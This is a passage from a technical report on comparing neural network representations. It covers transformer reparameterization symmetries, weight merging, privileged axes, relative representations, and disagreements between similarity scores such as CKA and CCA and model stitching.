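In a transformer, no nonlinearity acts separately on each unit of the residual stream. Normalization is the only nonlinear step between the stream and the blocks' weight matrices, so the type of normalization determines which transformations are permitted.

Many recent language models use RMSNorm, which divides each token's activations by their root-mean-square size and then multiplies each unit by a learned gain. The next weight matrix can absorb the gains, which leaves

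$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=\frac{\sqrt d\,x}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

for a row $x$ of $d$ activations. If $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix and $c$ a positive number, then $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(c\,xQ)=\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)\,Q$, because a rotation does not change the length of $x$ and the division removes $c$. To leave the model's function unchanged, we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by $cQ$, and every matrix that reads from it by $Q^{\top}$. A map that stretched some directions more than others would change the lengths of different tokens by different factors, and no fixed weight matrix could undo that.

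LayerNorm also subtracts the average activation across a token's units, so adding the same number to every unit doesn't change its output. A permitted rotation must therefore leave the direction (1, 1, …, 1), along which all units change equally, in place. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, writes this condition as $R\mathbf 1=\mathbf 1$ for an orthogonal matrix $R$. With 512 units, this small restriction reduces the rotations' degrees of freedom from 130,816 under RMSNorm to 130,305 under LayerNorm.

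Karasan applied five such transformations to each of five language models, four with RMSNorm and one with LayerNorm. The models' output tokens on the test prompts stayed the same. But the number of principal components that stand out against randomly shuffled columns, which depends on the individual units, changed for a median of 79% of the texts. Scores computed from the Gram matrix changed by less than one part in ten million. The component count of such a model therefore partly reflects an arbitrary choice of axes.

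The other parts of a transformer permit different maps. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, derive them as follows:

- **Attention heads.** The layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order does not matter.
- **Queries and keys.** A head uses only the dot products between its queries and keys. Multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix $M$ and the keys by the transpose of $M^{-1}$ leaves these products unchanged. Some ways of encoding token positions restrict the choice of $M$.
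- **Values.** Any invertible map of a head's values cancels if the output weights apply its inverse.
- **Feed-forward units.** The hidden units permit permutations. In gated versions, which multiply two branches together, each unit also permits a nonzero scale factor on the branch without a nonlinearity.

A ReLU-group stitcher should therefore work badly on the residual stream. Godfrey and colleagues tried it on vision transformers that reached 98% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the penalties were large when they stitched after each block.

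### Evidence from merging weights

These symmetries show which transformations a network could undergo, but not which ones separate two trained networks. Research on merging models provides some evidence about the latter. Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually gives a network that performs badly, partly because their units do not line up. Researchers therefore transform one network, without changing its function, before averaging. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss of a weighted average of the two networks' parameters exceeds the same weighted average of their losses.

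This is a stricter test than stitching because the transformation has to align all the layers at once and cannot fix a mismatch by changing what either network computes.

Permutations are often enough to align simple networks, but transformers seem to need a broader class of transformations. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) trained small vision transformers and GPT-2-style language models from scratch and compared several alignments. In the table, "trained" means they fitted the alignment by gradient descent on the loss of the averaged network.

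| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Matching weights, with rotations | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Trained, with only permutations | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Trained, with rotations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the method could rotate the residual stream or just reorder its units. Rotations removed the barrier for the vision models and cut it by about three quarters for the language models. A rotation of these vision models' 256 units has 32,640 adjustable numbers, so some of the improvement could come from flexible fitting. But Theus and colleagues measured the barriers on test data, so memorizing the training examples can't fully explain the improvement.

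The fitting method matters here as it does in stitching. Matching the weights directly did only about as well as trained permutations, even though it also allowed rotations. When Theus and colleagues trained the alignment further, the improvement came mainly from small corrections to the rotation, while the permutations from weight matching hardly changed.

*Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) found that rotating queries and keys together also improves merging. Li and Shen transformed both networks to bring them closer together, using invertible maps inside the attention heads as well as rotations of the stream. For two Pythia language models with 160 million parameters, the barrier fell from 6.28 to 0.18, or to 0.37 without the maps inside the heads. For a large vision transformer, it fell from 6.47 to 0.66, and the averaged networks kept more than 69% accuracy on ImageNet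 at every mixing proportion. Matching the weights alone had barely helped in either case.

The barrier stayed low for Pythia models with 6.9 billion parameters but was much higher for OLMo-7B, a language model of similar size. Architectural symmetries therefore do not explain every difference between separately trained transformers. Some researchers still work on permutations alone, as in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026).

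### Preferred axes

Some units in the residual stream have a special role, even when the architecture permits every rotation of the stream and one might expect training to settle on an arbitrary one. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual stream units, and found that 20 to 60 units in a typical layer sometimes took extreme values.

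They measured this with kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher for distributions with more extreme values. If the model's features pointed in random directions, one token's activations should look like draws from a bell curve. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, but randomly rotating the activations brought it down to almost exactly 3. The extreme values were therefore concentrated on particular units.

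The model's performance did not depend on these axes. Elhage and colleagues rotated the weights of a trained RMSNorm model, and the loss barely changed from its baseline of about 3.02. They also trained models with random rotations built in between the stream and the blocks, and these performed as well as the ordinary model. After ruling out normalization and rounding errors as the cause, they suspected the optimizer, Adam.

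Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights along the gradient, so if we rotate the weights, the steps rotate with them. Adam instead divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, so its path depends on the axes. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter language model with both methods. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with gradient descent, although gradient descent took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) kept Adam but computed its gradient statistics along rotated axes, which effectively eliminated the extreme values.

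Extreme values on certain units do not imply that different models use their units in similar ways. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using 12 language models. For each unit in one model, they found the most strongly correlated unit in another, then measured the correlation on new sentences. It averaged 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small, but the models' own axes gave the higher correlation in all 12 pairs of models. The best rotation they could find aligned the models far better than the models' own axes did.

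They also followed Pythia models through training. The gap between the original and rotated axes grew from 0.003 at the start to about 0.014. So the preference for certain axes comes mostly from training, as the Adam explanation predicts, though this experiment did not vary the optimizer.

The preference is stronger in vision networks. de Varda and colleagues report that the original axes of convolutional networks come much closer to the best possible alignment. This fits Khosla and Williams's suggestion that the nonlinearity causes the preference. Godfrey and colleagues counted how many units of a ResNet-50 responded to a recognizable concept, such as a texture or an object. The number fell as they rotated the activations, but not in a version without ReLU at the end of each residual block. They had trained that version with gradient descent, so neither the nonlinearity nor the optimizer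 favoured any axes at those layers.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, note that neuroscientists increasingly use methods such as RSA, CCA and CKA, which disregard what individual neurons respond to. Preferred axes can still affect the scores. A few extreme units may largely determine the CKA between two language models, as one enlarged unit did in the earlier example.

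### Choosing a measure for each layer

For each type of layer, the table lists measures that ignore roughly the same transformations that the architecture permits. The last column gives the family of stitching maps made up of the same transformations.

| Layer | Suitable measure | Matching stitcher |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer with ReLU | ReLU-Procrustes or ReLU-CKA | Permutation with positive scaling |
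| Hidden layer with sigmoid or GELU | Permutation matching distance | Permutation |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Linear CKA or Procrustes cosine | Orthogonal with isotropic scaling |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | The same, after subtracting each token's mean | The same, on the centred activations |
| Linear layer, or values within one attention head | Mean CCA | Invertible linear |

In a network with LayerNorm, every block subtracts each token's mean before using the residual stream. The researcher should subtract it too, or the similarity score will include activity that the model never uses. The architecture then permits any rotation of the remaining directions. Many similarity measures also subtract each unit's mean over the inputs and so ignore shifts, which ReLU and RMSNorm do not permit. The researcher can either skip this second subtraction or give the stitcher a bias so that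 it can also undo shifts.

A measure matched to the architecture tests only whether two layers are the same up to changes that leave the network's function intact. Two Myrtle CNNs fail that test at their ReLU layers, yet an unrestricted linear stitcher joins them with almost no loss of accuracy. CCA or regression is better for measuring what the receiving network could use after a linear conversion, even at a ReLU layer, provided there are many more inputs than units. A permutation measure is appropriate for testing whether individual units play the same role in two language models, even in the residual stream, where the architecture permits any rotation.

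## Using a geometric alignment as the stitcher

In direct matching, the stitcher can be the map that Procrustes or linear regression fits to compute its score. CKA and RSA only compare tables of similarities, so they don't produce a map. A CKA of 1 implies that a suitable rotation exists, but a researcher still has to run Procrustes to find it.

The most direct way to test whether a measure ignores the right transformations for a given pair of networks is to stitch them with the map the measure fits. Suppose the Procrustes cosine between two layers is 0.9, so the best rotation and scaling leave 19% of the receiver's variance unexplained. The score doesn't show whether the head needs that 19%. If the network stitched with this map works, the head doesn't need it. If it fails but a general linear map works, the networks also differ by a stretch that matters to the head, and a measure such as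 CCA suits them better. A stitcher trained on the task gives weaker evidence, because it may succeed without making the two sets of activations alike.

### From paired inputs to an accuracy

Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, used direct matching with a small set of paired inputs (anchors). A pair can be one input that both networks process, or two inputs with the same meaning, such as a news article and its photograph. They first standardized every unit to mean zero and variance one, using statistics from the anchors alone. They then fitted orthogonal and linear maps in closed form, and affine maps by gradient descent on the activations. After mapping the activations, they converted them back to the receiver's scale and measured the stitched network's accuracy on new inputs. Researchers call this "zero-shot" stitching because nobody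 trains the stitched network.

Standardization changes which representations an orthogonal map can match. If the stretched copy from earlier is turned by 45 degrees, a rotation relates the two versions exactly, so their Procrustes cosine is 1. After standardization, the units of the first matrix are uncorrelated, while those of the second have a correlation of 0.8. No rotation can then turn one into the other, and the cosine falls to 0.89. Standardization also removes any separate rescaling of the units, which Procrustes alone cannot do. The "orthogonal" stitchers in these experiments therefore rescale each unit, apply a rotation, and then rescale each unit again.

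### Pretrained encoders

Maiorca and colleagues applied the procedure to six pretrained image encoders and a similar number of language models. The head was a linear classifier trained on one encoder's output, and the source was another encoder. They used about as many anchors as the encoders had units. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Dataset | Intact | No map | Orthogonal | Linear | Affine |
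|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 classes | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| MNIST | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| TREC (questions) | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| AG News | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
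| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The orthogonal map beat the linear map on all nine tasks and matched or beat the affine map on six. The affine map was better by one to three points on the other three, Fashion MNIST, MNIST and TREC. Maiorca and colleagues conclude that the transformation between these encoders is mostly orthogonal.

The linear family contains every orthogonal map, so its lower accuracy must come from how the map is fitted. An encoder with 768 units and 768 anchors gives 589,824 equations, exactly as many as a linear map has weights. Least squares can then reproduce the anchors almost perfectly, including their noise, and does badly on new inputs. An orthogonal map has about half as many degrees of freedom and cannot magnify noise by stretching a low-variance direction. The affine results support this explanation. Standardization already removes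 shifts, so the affine and linear families are nearly equivalent here, yet affine maps scored two to eight points higher, probably because gradient descent fitted less of the noise.

The experiment therefore shows that a rotation is close enough for a linear classifier and is the safest choice when anchors are scarce, but it does not rule out other differences between the encoders. When Maiorca and colleagues scaled each input's activations to length one instead of standardizing the units, orthogonal maps still reached 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.68 on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, so rescaling the units accounts for little of the maps' success with images.

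### Autoencoders

Lähner and Moeller (2024), in *On the Direct Alignment of Latent Spaces*, reached a different conclusion with autoencoders. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers (the latent representation), and its decoder rebuilds the image from it. They trained convolutional autoencoders on MNIST from different random starts, then fed latent representations from one into the decoder of another. To convert between the two latent spaces, they compared a rigid map (a rotation or reflection plus a shift), a linear map and a three-layer perceptron. The table gives the reconstruction error (lower is better), and the perceptron result is the best of three sizes.

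| Latent units | Anchors | Intact | Rigid | Linear | Perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 0.514 | 0.705 | 0.560 | 0.863 |
| 10 | All training images | 0.514 | 0.704 | 0.549 | 0.531 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.476 | 0.551 | 0.500 | 0.673 |
| 50 | All training images | 0.476 | 0.536 | 0.485 | 0.486 |
| 100 | 300 | 0.473 | 0.517 | 0.478 | 0.589 |
| 100 | All training images | 0.473 | 0.508 | 0.476 | 0.481 |

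The linear map beat the rigid one in every row. Adding anchors hardly helped the rigid map, so its error came from the restriction to rigid maps rather than from a poor fit. These autoencoders therefore differ by more than a rotation. The perceptron needed far more data, but with 10 latent units and all the training images it beat the linear map, which suggests that some of the difference between such narrow layers is nonlinear.

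The number of anchors explains part of the disagreement with Maiorca and colleagues. Every anchored row in the table has at least twice as many anchors as units, which is enough to determine a linear map. When Lähner and Moeller used only the ten class averages as anchors for 50 latent units, the order reversed, and the rigid map had a lower error (0.660) than the linear one (0.747).

The task is also part of the explanation, because a classifier's head has to put each input on the right side of a few boundaries, while a decoder uses every latent direction to rebuild the image. Maiorca and colleagues also stitched autoencoders, using 1,000 anchors for 500 latent units, and found the same order as Lähner and Moeller, with smaller gaps. On MNIST, the cosine between converted and target representations was 0.94 with affine maps and 0.90 with orthogonal ones, while the reconstruction error rounded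 to 0.02 for both. They concluded that the maps between image autoencoders form a larger class than the orthogonal group.

The gap was wider when the two networks had different architectures. On Fashion MNIST, Lähner and Moeller stitched a convolutional encoder into a decoder made of fully connected layers, with 50 latent units and 100 anchors. The receiver's own error was 0.094. Even a linear map more than doubled it, to 0.241, and a rigid map raised it to 1.805.

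### Relative representations

The tables that RSA compares can themselves serve as a common coordinate system. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, describe each input by its cosine similarity to a fixed list of anchors. If $x$ is the input's row of activations and $a_1,\dots,a_k$ are the anchors' rows, its relative representation is

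$$r(x)=\big(\cos(x,a_1),\dots,\cos(x,a_k)\big),\qquad \cos(x,a)=\frac{x\,a^{\top}}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert a\rVert}.$$

Rotations and reflections leave the dot product and lengths in this formula unchanged, and positive scale factors cancel, even if they differ between inputs. The only linear maps that preserve the angles between all possible points are orthogonal maps combined with isotropic scaling, so relative representations are invariant to the same linear maps as CKA.

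Shifting the activations changes their relative representations. In the example from the start of this report, the cat, dog and truck activations are (3, 1), (3, 3) and (0, 2). With the cat and the truck as anchors, the dog's relative representation is (0.89, 0.71). A quarter turn or a doubling leaves it unchanged, but stretching the second unit tenfold changes it to (0.98, 1.00), and adding 5 to the first unit changes it to (0.97, 1.00).

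To stitch two networks, a researcher trains a head on one encoder's relative representations, then gives it another encoder's relative representations, computed with the same anchors. If the encoders differ only by a rotation and scaling, both give the head the same inputs. The encoders may have different widths, because the length of $r(x)$ is the number of anchors. But the head must be trained on relative representations, so this method doesn't test whether an existing receiver can use the source's activations.

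*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* includes a method that removes this drawback by inverting the relative representation on the receiver's side. Let $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ hold the anchors' activations in the source and receiver, each row scaled to length one. For a source row $\hat x$ of length one, the relative representation is $\hat x\hat A^{\top}$. Solving for the receiver activations with the same cosines gives $\hat x M$, where

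$$M=\hat A^{\top}(\hat B^{\top})^{+}.$$

If $\hat B=\hat AQ$ and the anchors span the activation space, then $M=Q$. This is the rotation that Procrustes would find, apart from the row lengths, which the cosines discard.

Moschella and colleagues tested stitching with text encoders of different architectures. On TREC, a head trained on ordinary activations scored 91.7 with its own encoder and 21.5 with another. With relative representations, the scores were 88.1 and 75.9. They also stitched autoencoders trained from different random starts. Stitching raised the average reconstruction error from 1.6 to 100.6 with ordinary latent representations and from 2.8 to 8.2 with relative ones.

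A directly fitted map usually works better than relative representations. In the comparison by Maiorca and colleagues, relative representations scored 0.80 on CIFAR-10, 0.30 on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and 0.16 on DBpedia, while orthogonal maps scored 0.93, 0.71 and 0.66. Rotations affect neither method, so something else must cause the gap. It may arise because Procrustes uses all the anchors together to estimate one map, while each coordinate of a relative representation depends on a single anchor.

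### Combining or enlarging the invariances

Other measures, such as Euclidean distance to the anchors, can replace cosine similarity. Euclidean distances stay the same under shifts but change under scaling, the reverse of cosine similarity. In the example, the dog is 2 from the cat and 3.2 from the truck. Both distances stay the same when every point shifts by 5 and double when every activation doubles.

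In *From Bricks to Bridges*, Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues (2023) argue that no single similarity function suits every pair of networks, because the transformation between two networks is rarely known in advance. They compute several relative representations of each input, each with its own similarity function, and train a component to merge them into one representation of the same size. This helps because the trained component can use whichever similarities are useful. It does not enlarge the invariance class, because the combined representations are unchanged only under transformations that leave every similarity in them unchanged.

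The reported "stitching index" is the stitched network's score divided by the score without stitching. In one set of classification experiments, the combination reached an index of 1, so stitching didn't lower the score. The combination was also more accurate than the individual similarity functions in most comparisons.

Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, chose a larger invariance class instead. They replaced the cosine with

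$$s(x,a)=(x-\mu)\,\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)^{\top},$$

where $\mu$ is the layer's mean and $\Sigma$ its covariance matrix. If every row $x$ becomes $xA+c$ for an invertible matrix $A$, the covariance becomes $A^{\top}\Sigma A$. The factors of $A$ cancel and the shift $c$ drops out, so the similarity ignores every invertible affine map, as CCA does. In practice, they mixed $\Sigma$ with a multiple of the identity for numerical stability. This makes the invariance only approximate, as in partial whitening.

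They also learned the anchors. Each anchor is a weighted average of many inputs, with the same weights for every encoder. With 300 anchors, a head trained on a vision transformer and tested on RexNet, a convolutional network, scored 78.3 on the 20 classes of CIFAR-100. Using cosine similarities to random anchors gave 53.1, and a head trained on RexNet's own activations scored 81.6. A retrieval test on 3,300 sentences generated from templates matched each sentence's GPT-2 representation to its nearest neighbour among TinyLlama's representations. The share of matches that were the same sentence rose from 1.7% to 95.7%.

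The large gains in accuracy required both the new similarity and learned anchors, so the ablation doesn't support attributing them to affine invariance alone. With random anchors, the new similarity was often less accurate than the cosine, and learned anchors barely improved the cosine's accuracy. The comparison with random anchors is also uneven, because performance levelled off only when the learned anchors drew on 5,000 to 10,000 paired inputs. The 300 learned anchors therefore contain far more information about how the encoders correspond than 300 individual inputs do.

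### Distances measured through the head

Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, replaced the cosine with a distance that depends on the head. For activations $z$ and an anchor $a$, they place points $\gamma_0,\dots,\gamma_N$ at equal steps along the straight line from $z$ to $a$. They pass each point through the head $h$ and add up the changes in its output:

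$$\ell(z,a)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert h(\gamma_j)-h(\gamma_{j-1})\rVert.$$

(The published version also multiplies by a constant step size.) Directions that don't affect the head's output add nothing to this length. For example, a noisy unit with zero outgoing weights has no effect on it, though the unit would lower CKA.

The idea comes from geodesics, the shortest paths on a curved surface. If a second network's activations are $T(z)$ and its head undoes $T$, the shortest path has the same length in both networks for any smooth, invertible $T$, even a nonlinear one. Finding shortest paths is slow, so Yu and colleagues use straight lines instead. The lengths of these lines are guaranteed to match only when $T$ is affine, because affine maps keep lines straight and the points along them evenly spaced, while a nonlinear $T$ bends them. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 autoencoders, the distances from this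 approximation had a rank correlation of at least 0.99 with true geodesic distances.

Yu and colleagues used these nonlinear distances to stitch autoencoders with only five anchors. They used the distances only to match each of 10,000 inputs in one network to the most similar relative representation in the other, then fitted a linear map to all the matched pairs as the stitcher. The reconstructions looked almost perfect, while a linear map fitted to the five anchors alone did poorly.

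In *Latent Functional Maps*, Fumero, Pegoraro and colleagues (2024) also infer the remaining pairs from a few anchors. They do this by matching smooth patterns over the inputs in each network, and then fit an orthogonal map. Their retrieval results stopped improving after five anchors. The method in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* needs no anchors, which suggests that the arrangement of the samples alone is often enough to recover the alignment. A simple map may need many pairs to fit accurately, but the researcher does not have to supply them all.

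For pretrained image models, Yu and colleagues trained a classifier on each model to serve as $h$, then a second classifier on the resulting relative representations. They averaged accuracy over all combinations of four models, including each model paired with itself. Replacing cosines with this method raised the average from 0.91 to 0.96 on CIFAR-10, from 0.38 to 0.59 on SVHN (a dataset of house numbers), and from 0.53 to 0.60 on CUB (a dataset of bird species), but lowered it from 0.55 to 0.50 on ImageNet. Counting only combinations of different models, the CUB average rose from 0.47 to 0.54.

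Better stitching did not require more similar representations of individual images. On CIFAR-10, the same distances were worse than cosines at finding the same image in another model, with a mean reciprocal rank (1 if the right image always comes first) of 0.05 against 0.13. This may be because distances measured through a classifier shrink the differences among images of one class, and those differences help retrieval but not classification.

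### Task, modality and pretraining

Almudévar and Ortega found that stitched networks keep more of their accuracy on broad classes than on narrow ones. The same holds for relative representations. Moschella and colleagues joined a small vision transformer to a head trained on a larger one. On the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, the stitched network kept 92% of the score that the head reached with its own encoder. With the same encoders on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, it kept 61%.

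Text encoders were harder to align than image encoders. In Maiorca and colleagues' results, the orthogonal map kept 93% to 98% of the intact accuracy on image tasks, but only 85% to 91% on three of the four text tasks. The fourth, IMDB, is uninformative because the intact heads scored only 11 points above chance. Maiorca and colleagues suggest that text encoders store more information in the length of the activations, since scaling every input to length one hurt text more than images. The evidence for this is thin. Scaling lowered the orthogonal map's score on DBpedia from 0.66 to 0.60, but it didn't lower any of the affine map's text scores.

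Alignment can also work across languages and between text and images. Moschella and colleagues used a separate encoder for each language, with translated reviews as anchors. A head they trained on English reviews scored 90 on English, 83 on Spanish, 78 on French and 66 on Japanese. Maiorca and colleagues fitted orthogonal maps between text and image encoders using 2,000 pairs of news articles and photographs. Some image classifiers became more accurate when they received converted text instead of images, because the text encoders worked better for this task.

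The effects of architecture and pretraining are hard to separate because most of these studies reuse published models that differ in both. In the bird experiment by Yu and colleagues, cosine-based stitching between two vision transformers reached 0.64 in one direction and 0.67 in the other. Pairing either one with DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, gave 0.56 to 0.60, and pairs that included ResNet-50, a convolutional network, gave 0.22 to 0.44. Architecture seems to have mattered more than whether the model was trained with labels, although ResNet-50 was also the weakest model with its own head, at 0.52.

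## Where similarity scores and stitching disagree

Similarity scores and stitching often disagree about trained networks. The disagreements below don't contradict the containment argument, which guarantees a good stitch only when the score is perfect and the stitching family contains every map the measure ignores. The argument doesn't rule out a good stitch when the score is low or a failed one when the score is 0.99, and both happen.

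### Low scores with working stitches

Csiszárik and colleagues cut a widened ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and stitched it to itself with a linear map that started as the identity. They trained the map for two epochs on a loss with one term to keep the network's performance up and another to penalize the CKA between the activations before and after the map. CKA fell from 1 to below 0.7, while accuracy hardly changed. For comparison, when they stitched separately trained ResNets in the usual way, the CKA between the converted activations and the receiving network's own averaged 0.92.

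The source and receiver here are the same network, so every measure gives their original activations a perfect score. The low CKA score is between the stitcher's output and the activations the head normally receives. The experiment therefore shows how much distortion a head can tolerate, not that CKA gave the wrong score to a pair of networks.

A small distortion can lower CKA this far. With 100 uncorrelated units of equal variance, multiplying one unit by 3.5 lowers CKA to 0.70. The head's output barely changes if it gives that unit little weight. Klabunde and colleagues describe a related experiment in which researchers set the CKA scores between several layers to values chosen in advance, with almost no effect on the network's function.

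Csiszárik and colleagues also tracked several measures while training an ordinary stitcher between two Tiny-10 networks, starting from the least squares map and using task loss matching. As the stitched network improved, both CKA and the regression $R^2$ between the converted activations and the receiver's own fell. $R^2$ had to fall, because the least squares map has the highest $R^2$ of any linear map. The fall in CKA was not inevitable, so it is better evidence that the head's performance depends on something other than overall geometric similarity. CCA could not change as the stitcher trained, because it ignores invertible linear maps. SVCCA fluctuated without following performance.

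CKA is also a poor objective for fitting a stitcher. Rotating the stitcher's output leaves CKA unchanged, but most rotations make the output useless to the head.

Bansal and colleagues found low scores between networks that had not been altered to produce them. They compared CKA with stitching in several CIFAR-10 experiments:

| Networks compared | CKA | Stitching result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels (SimCLR) and with labels | 0.35 to 0.9, depending on the layer | Penalty of at most 3 points |
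| Quarter width and double width | 0.7 to 0.9 | Wider layers improve a narrower network |
| 5,000 and 25,000 training images | As low as 0 | Layers trained on more images improve a network trained on fewer |
| Untrained and trained, early layers | High | Low penalty |

The two methods agree in the last row. For the SimCLR pair, Bansal and colleagues conclude that the networks differ only in directions that do not matter for classification. For the pairs that differ in width or training data, they conclude that one network has learned a better version of a compatible representation. CKA and stitching may also disagree partly because flattened CKA treats image positions as separate units and a 1×1 stitcher does not.

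Two layers can have a CKA near 0 even when they share most of their units. Suppose they share 100 uncorrelated units of variance 1, and each also has one unit of variance 100 that is unrelated to anything in the other layer. CKA is 100/10,100, or about 0.01, because it squares the variances. Mean CCA is about 0.99. An affine stitcher can pass on all 100 shared units, so the stitch is perfect if the receiver's head doesn't use its one large unit.

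Bansal and colleagues add 1,000 noise units to a representation, which also lowers CKA, although an affine stitcher can give them zero weight. If the representation starts with 512 units, and all 1,512 units are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the CKA between the original and expanded representations is $\sqrt{512/1512}$, or 0.58.

Mean CCA stays at 1 in this example because it averages over the units of the smaller layer, all of which are still present in the larger one. But if two copies of the layer each receive their own 1,000 noise units, mean CCA and CKA both fall to 512/1512, or 0.34. Stitching still works in both directions, as long as the heads ignore the noise.

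A similarity measure that ignored every added unit would be useless, because it would give every layer the same score. For any two layers $X$ and $Z$, each compared with the same third layer, adding the units of $Z$ to $X$ would not change the score of $X$, and adding the units of $X$ to $Z$ would not change the score of $Z$. Both additions give the same combined layer, apart from the order of the units, so $X$ and $Z$ would have the same score. Ignoring only the useless units requires information about which units the head uses, and the recorded activations do not contain it.

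### The same function with a different geometry

The noise units are one example of a more general freedom, which Braun and colleagues worked out in full for linear networks that compute $W_2W_1x$. Suppose the task is to turn the input $(x_1,x_2)$ into $(4x_1,x_2)$ with two hidden units. Any invertible $W_1$ will do, but the similarity between the hidden activations for inputs $x$ and $x'$ is

$$x^{\top}W_1^{\top}W_1\,x',$$

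which changes with the choice of $W_1$.

If we also require the smallest possible sum of squared weights, both layers must share the work equally. In this example, $W_1$ has to double $x_1$ and leave $x_2$ alone, up to a rotation or reflection $R$. In general, if the required map has the singular value decomposition $USV^{\top}$, the smallest weights are

$$W_1=R\sqrt S\,V^{\top},\qquad W_2=U\sqrt S\,R^{\top}.$$

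The similarity becomes $x^{\top}VSV^{\top}x'$, whatever $R$ is.

Suppose the inputs are the four corners of the square from earlier. A network with $W_1$ equal to the identity leaves the square unchanged, while the network with the smallest weights doubles its width. Their CKA is 0.86, although both compute the same function and a linear stitcher can convert one representation into the other exactly by doubling or halving the first unit. CCA gives the pair a perfect score because, unlike CKA, it ignores the rescaling of a single unit.

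CCA and regression become unreliable when the inputs contain information that the task does not need, because the hidden layer can carry this information as long as the output weights cancel it. Braun and colleagues simulated random walks through the possible solutions and used regression to predict one network's hidden layer from another's. The $R^2$ depended mainly on how much irrelevant information each hidden layer was free to carry, and less on whether the two networks computed the same function.

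Among networks with the same function, $R^2$ was lowest when the source had the smallest weights and the target carried irrelevant information. The source lacks that information, so no linear map can supply it. A linear stitcher can still join the two networks perfectly on the training inputs. Regression and the stitcher choose from the same linear maps here, but they disagree because $R^2$ measures how well a map reproduces all of the target's activity, and the target's head needs only some of it.

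Even a rule that fixes the geometry may not make networks comparable, because a different rule can fix a different geometry. Braun and colleagues considered a second rule, which minimizes the size of the hidden activations on the training data plus the size of the output weights. This rule also determines the table of similarities uniquely, but the table generally differs from the one for the network with the smallest weights. The RSA score between a network that follows one rule and a network that follows the other is therefore generally below 1, even when both compute the same function.

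Nonlinear networks' hidden activations can also change without changing the networks' predictions. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, then rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stayed the same.

### Adding, duplicating and scaling units

Theiss and colleagues showed that, apart from reordering the units, a broad class of weight changes in one-hidden-layer networks alters the activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling units. They illustrated the consequences with XOR, a task whose output should be 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1.

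Here are two ReLU networks that solve XOR. Network A has the units $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$ and outputs their sum. Network B has the units $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ and outputs the first minus twice the second.

| Input | Units of A | Units of B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
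| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 |

The CKA between A and B is only 0.04 and mean CCA is 0.5, but affine stitching works perfectly in both directions. From A to B, the stitcher can set B's first unit to the sum of A's units and B's second unit to zero. From B to A, it can set A's first unit to B's first unit minus twice B's second, and A's second unit to zero.

The next table shows what happens when we change A without changing its output for any input.

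| Change to A | CKA with the original | Can an affine map turn the original activations into the new ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the units | 1 | Yes |
| Make unit 1 ten times as large and its outgoing weight a tenth as large | 0.75 | Yes |
| Duplicate unit 1 and halve the outgoing weight of each copy | 0.96 | Yes |
| Add $10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ with an outgoing weight of zero | 0.006 | No |

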